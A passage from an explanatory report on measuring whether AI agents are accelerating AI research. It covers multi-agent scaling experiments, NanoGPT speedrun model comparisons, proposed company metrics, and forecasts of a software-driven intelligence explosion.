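After six hours, a single agent had passed 34 percent of the tests, 128 agents 51 percent, and 1,024 agents 55 percent. Each doubling of the group added about 2.4 points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. Some of this decline may reflect harder tests rather than duplicated work.

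Anthropic has run a related test on 24-hour tasks. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that scores keep rising, with diminishing returns, as teams grow from 1 to 100 agents. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the performance of AI research agents as their number and working time increase. It also describes diminishing returns, but its formula assumes that scores level off at 100, so the fit is not independent evidence that they do.

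Tests without a comparison group are even less useful. *Avalon-M1* notes that about 10,000 agents worked at once on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and that nobody tried the problem with a single agent. The result shows that such a group can do remarkable research, but not how much its size contributed.

Two other experiments suggest that coordination tools help and cost little:

- In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents with specialized roles and shared experience wrote code for graphics chips that ran with 2 to 28 percent less delay than the code from agents working independently.
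- In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), the agent that coordinated the others accounted for only 1 to 2 percent of the cost of running the models. The experiment also varied the number of workers while keeping the total token budget fixed, which separates the benefit of dividing up the work from the benefit of doing more of it.

Neither result settles Trammell's question, because a tool that helps today's teams may not let teams keep growing as fast as AI labor would after automation.

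### Whether gains last and carry over

Better AI models do not by themselves show that AI is getting better at AI research. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a system can keep producing better agents without getting better at producing further improvements. A more direct test is to compare old and new models on the same research problem, with the same starting point and budget.

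Prime Intellect, an AI company, has run tests close to this on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. In this version, contestants try to reach a target in as few training steps as possible, mostly by changing the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

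In a later comparison, Prime Intellect started many models at 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82 percent of the gap, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent. Fable 5 made half of its improvement on the first day and needed another week for the rest. These results favor the proponents, because progress continued after the easy gains ran out and the newer model got much further than the older one. However, the models spent different amounts of time on the problem and may have seen the human solutions in their training data.

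A single test score can also mislead. On OpenAI's own NanoGPT test, the cheaper GPT‑5.6 Terra scored 14.5 percent, while the more capable GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 9.7 percent.

The contest's history also provides evidence on whether good ideas run out. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set up to March 2026, which together made training 31 times as fast. Original and non-obvious ideas appeared late as well as early, which counts against the simplest version of the critics' prediction. But directly borrowed ideas sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by a factor of 3, and ideas invented for the contest by only 1.6. In the later study, METR estimated that an original change took about eight times as much work per 1 percent of speedup as a borrowed one. An AI company at the frontier has fewer outside ideas to borrow than the contestants had, so its research may be closer to the original,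 more laborious kind.

The contest keeps the data and the model's task fixed, so it also helps separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data, as Ho and Whitfill want experiments to do. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size fixed, well below the usual threefold estimate, which includes better data. The gap does not measure the contribution of data, however, because some algorithms help more in models larger than the contest's.

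Researchers could test whether the improvements AI agents discover in small models carry over to larger ones by measuring their effect at several larger sizes. They would have to adjust the settings at each size, since a good idea can look useless with the wrong settings. They should also include some ideas that failed in small models, so the test doesn't miss any that help only at large scale, which may matter most.

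### What companies could publish

Companies could answer some of these questions without running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues name three big unknowns: how fast software efficiency grows inside AI companies, how research spending divides among its inputs, and how much AI contributes directly, such as the share of technical advances it produces.

The share of research spending that goes to running AIs as researchers would be especially informative, but no company has published it. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that one extra ECI point is about equivalent to running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the same AI. Multiplying that figure by the spending share gives the increase in research effort per point. If the share were 10 percent, each point would add only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort, far below the 15 percent needed for a self-sustaining acceleration.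 Reaching 15 percent would require at least half of all research spending to go to running AI researchers.

A single published percentage could therefore be strong evidence. But the estimate of what an ECI point is worth relies on work from 2023. The method also assumes, like the Jones equation, that enough copies of a weaker AI could replace a stronger one, so its figure may be too low.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, some of which would help separate the causes of faster progress.

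| Metric | What it would help show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | How fast software improves | Larger training runs and better data can also lower it |
| Number of researchers | How much human labor grew | It may rise during automation, if people become more valuable at the remaining tasks |
| Division of compute among activities | Whether a company moved compute from experiments to AI workers | The shift may reflect late adoption instead of better AI |
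| Share of research spending that goes to compute | Whether machines are replacing people | It also rises when experiments get larger |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work people still have to do | An hour spent choosing an experiment may matter more than a day spent coding |

These numbers are most useful together. For example, if progress doubled while headcount, experimental compute and the amount of AI labor all grew at their usual rates, the most likely explanation would be better AI.

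Anthropic and OpenAI have since published some figures of this kind, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither company has said what values of these metrics would make it limit automation. Announcing such values in advance would also help the wider debate, because people can easily interpret a new number as support for either view after seeing it.

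### Forecasts with a deadline

In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 8 people with experience in AI or AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters," people with excellent records on general questions. The respondents estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and software, is the factor by which developers would have had to scale up an older model's training to match a newer one.

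| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The two groups nearly agree once they assume that AI can do long, open-ended research. They would have learned little from better-than-human results on a benchmark of day-long tasks, since many already expected such results by 2027.

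Meeting the forecast requires more than tripling the speed of software progress. Suppose training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, close to the rates given earlier. If compute keeps that pace, software progress has to become nearly six times as fast for the combined pace to triple. Even the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic is far short of that. The two years must end before 2029, so they have to begin by the start of 2027.

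The forecast has some weaknesses as a test. A surge in spending on chips could satisfy it without any feedback, and an explosion that began in 2029 would come too late to count. A hypothetical panel of experts would also have to decide how much compute an old method would have needed to match a new model, which gets harder as the gap between the models widens.

Other forecasts concern automation rather than acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 estimated a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. If that happens, anyone who thinks some part of AI research will stay beyond AI until then would be wrong. It would not show whether the successor takes more or less time to build the next system than its own development took.

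### Results that should change minds

A critic should give up the claim that r is below 1 on fixed hardware if, for four or five doublings in a row, each doubling takes less time than the one before at a company whose staff, compute, and allocation of compute stay roughly constant. Weaker evidence should still answer particular objections. If a hundredfold increase in AI labor made research ten times as fast with the same experimental compute, the compute bottleneck would look much less serious. If changes that AI found in small models kept their full advantage in models a hundred times as large, the argument from scale dependence would be much weaker.

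Proponents of an explosion should become much more doubtful if, after an initial burst, doublings keep taking longer even though each new model is a better researcher than the last. It would also count heavily against an explosion if newer models got no further than older ones on the same problem with the same budget, or if adding agents to a group stopped helping at about the same group size whatever coordination tools they had.

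Both the fading loop and the accelerating loop predict that AI will write more code, that companies will run more agents, and that benchmark scores will jump in a year when staff and compute also surge, so these observations are weak evidence for choosing between the two views.

Someone mainly worried about a fast takeoff also needs to know the size of the initial jump, because recursive self-improvement can be fast at first even if each round yields smaller gains than the last.
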